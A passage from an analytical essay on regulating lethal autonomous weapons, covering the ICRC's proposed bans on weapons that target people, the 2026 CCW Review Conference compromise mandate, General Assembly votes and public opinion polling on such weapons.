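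In den Bosch's summary of the adopted text describes control as a means of ensuring compliance. If control has no other purpose, a state would have little reason to supervise a weapon that complied equally well without supervision. To reject this conclusion, the coalition needs a reason for control that does not depend on results, such as the claim that it violates a person's dignity for a machine to select them for death. The expert group deleted a reference to ethical considerations, so the text now contains little to support such a claim.

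### Weapons that target people

The expert group also left out a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC considers indispensable. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a clause barring states from developing or using a weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The wording on triggers closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. A second proposed clause would restrict the use of autonomous weapons "to military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The chair's earlier drafts included this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

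Both rules could be applied by inspecting the munition's target profile. In Case D, the ban would prevent the commander from adding enemy soldiers to the profile, so the munition would not attack the bathers. In Case C, the second rule would prohibit a profile that covers every vehicle, though the attack is already illegal. Neither rule would protect the passengers in Case B, because the radar beside them is a military objective by nature.

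The ICRC gives three reasons for the ban. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of striking civilians, the wounded or people who are surrendering. It also expects that once armies have anti-personnel weapons of this kind, police and security forces will adopt them, and armed groups or criminals will acquire them. The first reason is the most direct, but it also applies partly to weapons outside the ban. A munition that targets tanks may kill the crews inside and might not detect that a crew was trying to surrender. The ICRC's case therefore depends on tanks being easier than soldiers to identify as lawful targets, and on few civilians being in or near them.

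The ICRC describes its proposals as additional to existing IHL, an implicit concession that a general ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons would be new law. Governments that consider existing law sufficient can therefore accept the ICRC's account of the present rules and still reject the treaty it proposes.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's text, and finished early on 21 November. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying a Reuters report. Austria had argued in September that another mandate merely to discuss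 the subject would resolve nothing.

The United States and Russia maintain that existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that these weapons could have advantages under IHL. It called human control important for ensuring compliance, but thought each state should decide what form that control takes. The American delegation had objected to the term "human control" in March and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. China was less definite, but supported developing rules further within the CCW and a new mandate acceptable to everyone.

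Because the CCW works by consensus, one opponent can block a majority. In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) found that in the bargaining over these weapons, several great powers consistently oppose new regulation while weaker states form coalitions to gain influence. He concludes that these tendencies together prevent the mutual concessions scholars usually expect when everyone must agree. According to the Guardian's account in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Russia obstructed stricter limits in November and drew out the talks. The same report lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, even though such weapons could help it in the war it is fighting.

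The conference ended in a compromise. A News reports that the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how to apply and implement IHL for autonomous weapons. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

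The group now has to produce an instrument, whereas Russia wanted it to remain a forum for discussion. But the instrument might be non-binding and only restate IHL, and NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out that agreeing to continue the talks creates no new restrictions. A mandate confined to IHL also gives campaigners little room to add human rights law.

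Support for new rules is broader outside the CCW. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, that called for negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. A similar number, 166, had voted in December 2024 for an Assembly resolution that mainly arranged further consultations. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted far fewer states, about 95, in favour of a treaty. The difference is partly because the General Assembly has 193 members, and a state can vote to recommend an instrument without committing itself to a binding one.

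The General Assembly does not need consensus, so supporters could move the negotiations there. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 by negotiating outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could contain the ICRC's proposed bans and still not bind the states most likely to use the weapons. It might influence those states indirectly, for example if their allies refused to host such weapons.

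### What the polls asked

The polls most often cited in this debate come from Ipsos, a market research company. In late 2018, it asked about 18,800 people aged 16 to 64 in 26 countries how they felt about using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The question contrasted current drones with weapons that would select and attack targets "without human intervention". Sixty-one per cent opposed using such weapons, 22 per cent supported it and 17 per cent were unsure. Opposition was 56 per cent in an almost identical poll of 23 countries in January 2017, and 61 per cent in a poll of 28 countries in late 2020.

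The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the 2018 poll, though the question was fairly neutral. A bigger problem is that "lethal autonomous weapons" covers both a ship's gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that finds and attacks people, and respondents probably imagined the drone. Ipsos also recruits online, so its samples in countries such as India and China are more urban and educated than the population. Even so, governments that resist a treaty can hardly claim that their citizens are enthusiastic about the weapons, since 52 per cent of respondents in the United States and 59 per cent in Russia opposed them in 2018.

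None of these polls asked about a weapon that obeys the law better than soldiers do, but the reasons people gave in 2018 suggest how they might respond to one. Among the 61 per cent who were opposed, 66 per cent said that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 per cent said that they would be unaccountable. Those who raised the moral objection were therefore about 40 per cent of everyone polled. If they meant what they said, better compliance with the law would not change their minds, but the rest might be open to persuasion.

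Experiments suggest that many Americans' views of autonomous weapons depend on the circumstances. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka varied, among other things, how prone to error an autonomous weapon was compared with one that people operate. This comparison significantly affected Americans' attitudes, but the study found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people more opposed. Michael Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) found that Americans became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when told that other countries were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops.

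These experiments come closest to asking about a law-abiding weapon, but making fewer errors is not the same as obeying the law. In Case C, the munition makes no error. An older survey asked directly about legal and ethical standards. Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin, who later designed the ethical governor, reported it in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007). About two thirds of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59 per cent thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an unethical order. However, the survey was completed by only about 430 online volunteers, who do not represent any country's population. It shows that the idea of a weapon that refuses orders appeals to some people, but it is weak evidence of how many.

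### What opinion can show about duty

Polls alone cannot establish a legal duty, because customary law depends on states, not poll respondents. The Martens clause does refer to the dictates of public conscience, so a lawyer could cite the Ipsos figures as evidence of them. But opinions that change when people learn about error rates or foreign rivals are weak evidence of a settled conscience. The votes of 163 governments matter more to lawyers, though they are also ambiguous, because states that call for new rules may be admitting that current law does not contain them.

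Public opinion does not settle the moral question either. Majorities have approved of terrible things in wartime, and a majority in favour of Case C would not make it right to attack families in their cars. But a moral theory should still explain a widespread feeling that machines should not kill people, either by finding a good reason for it or by showing why it misleads. To find out which, researchers would have to describe a weapon that carries out fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do, make sure that respondents believe the description, and ask whether they still object.

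A government can also act on public opinion without claiming that the opinion reveals a duty. Citizens may decide they do not want their army to use a certain weapon, even a lawful and accurate one, and a treaty is a normal way to carry out that decision.
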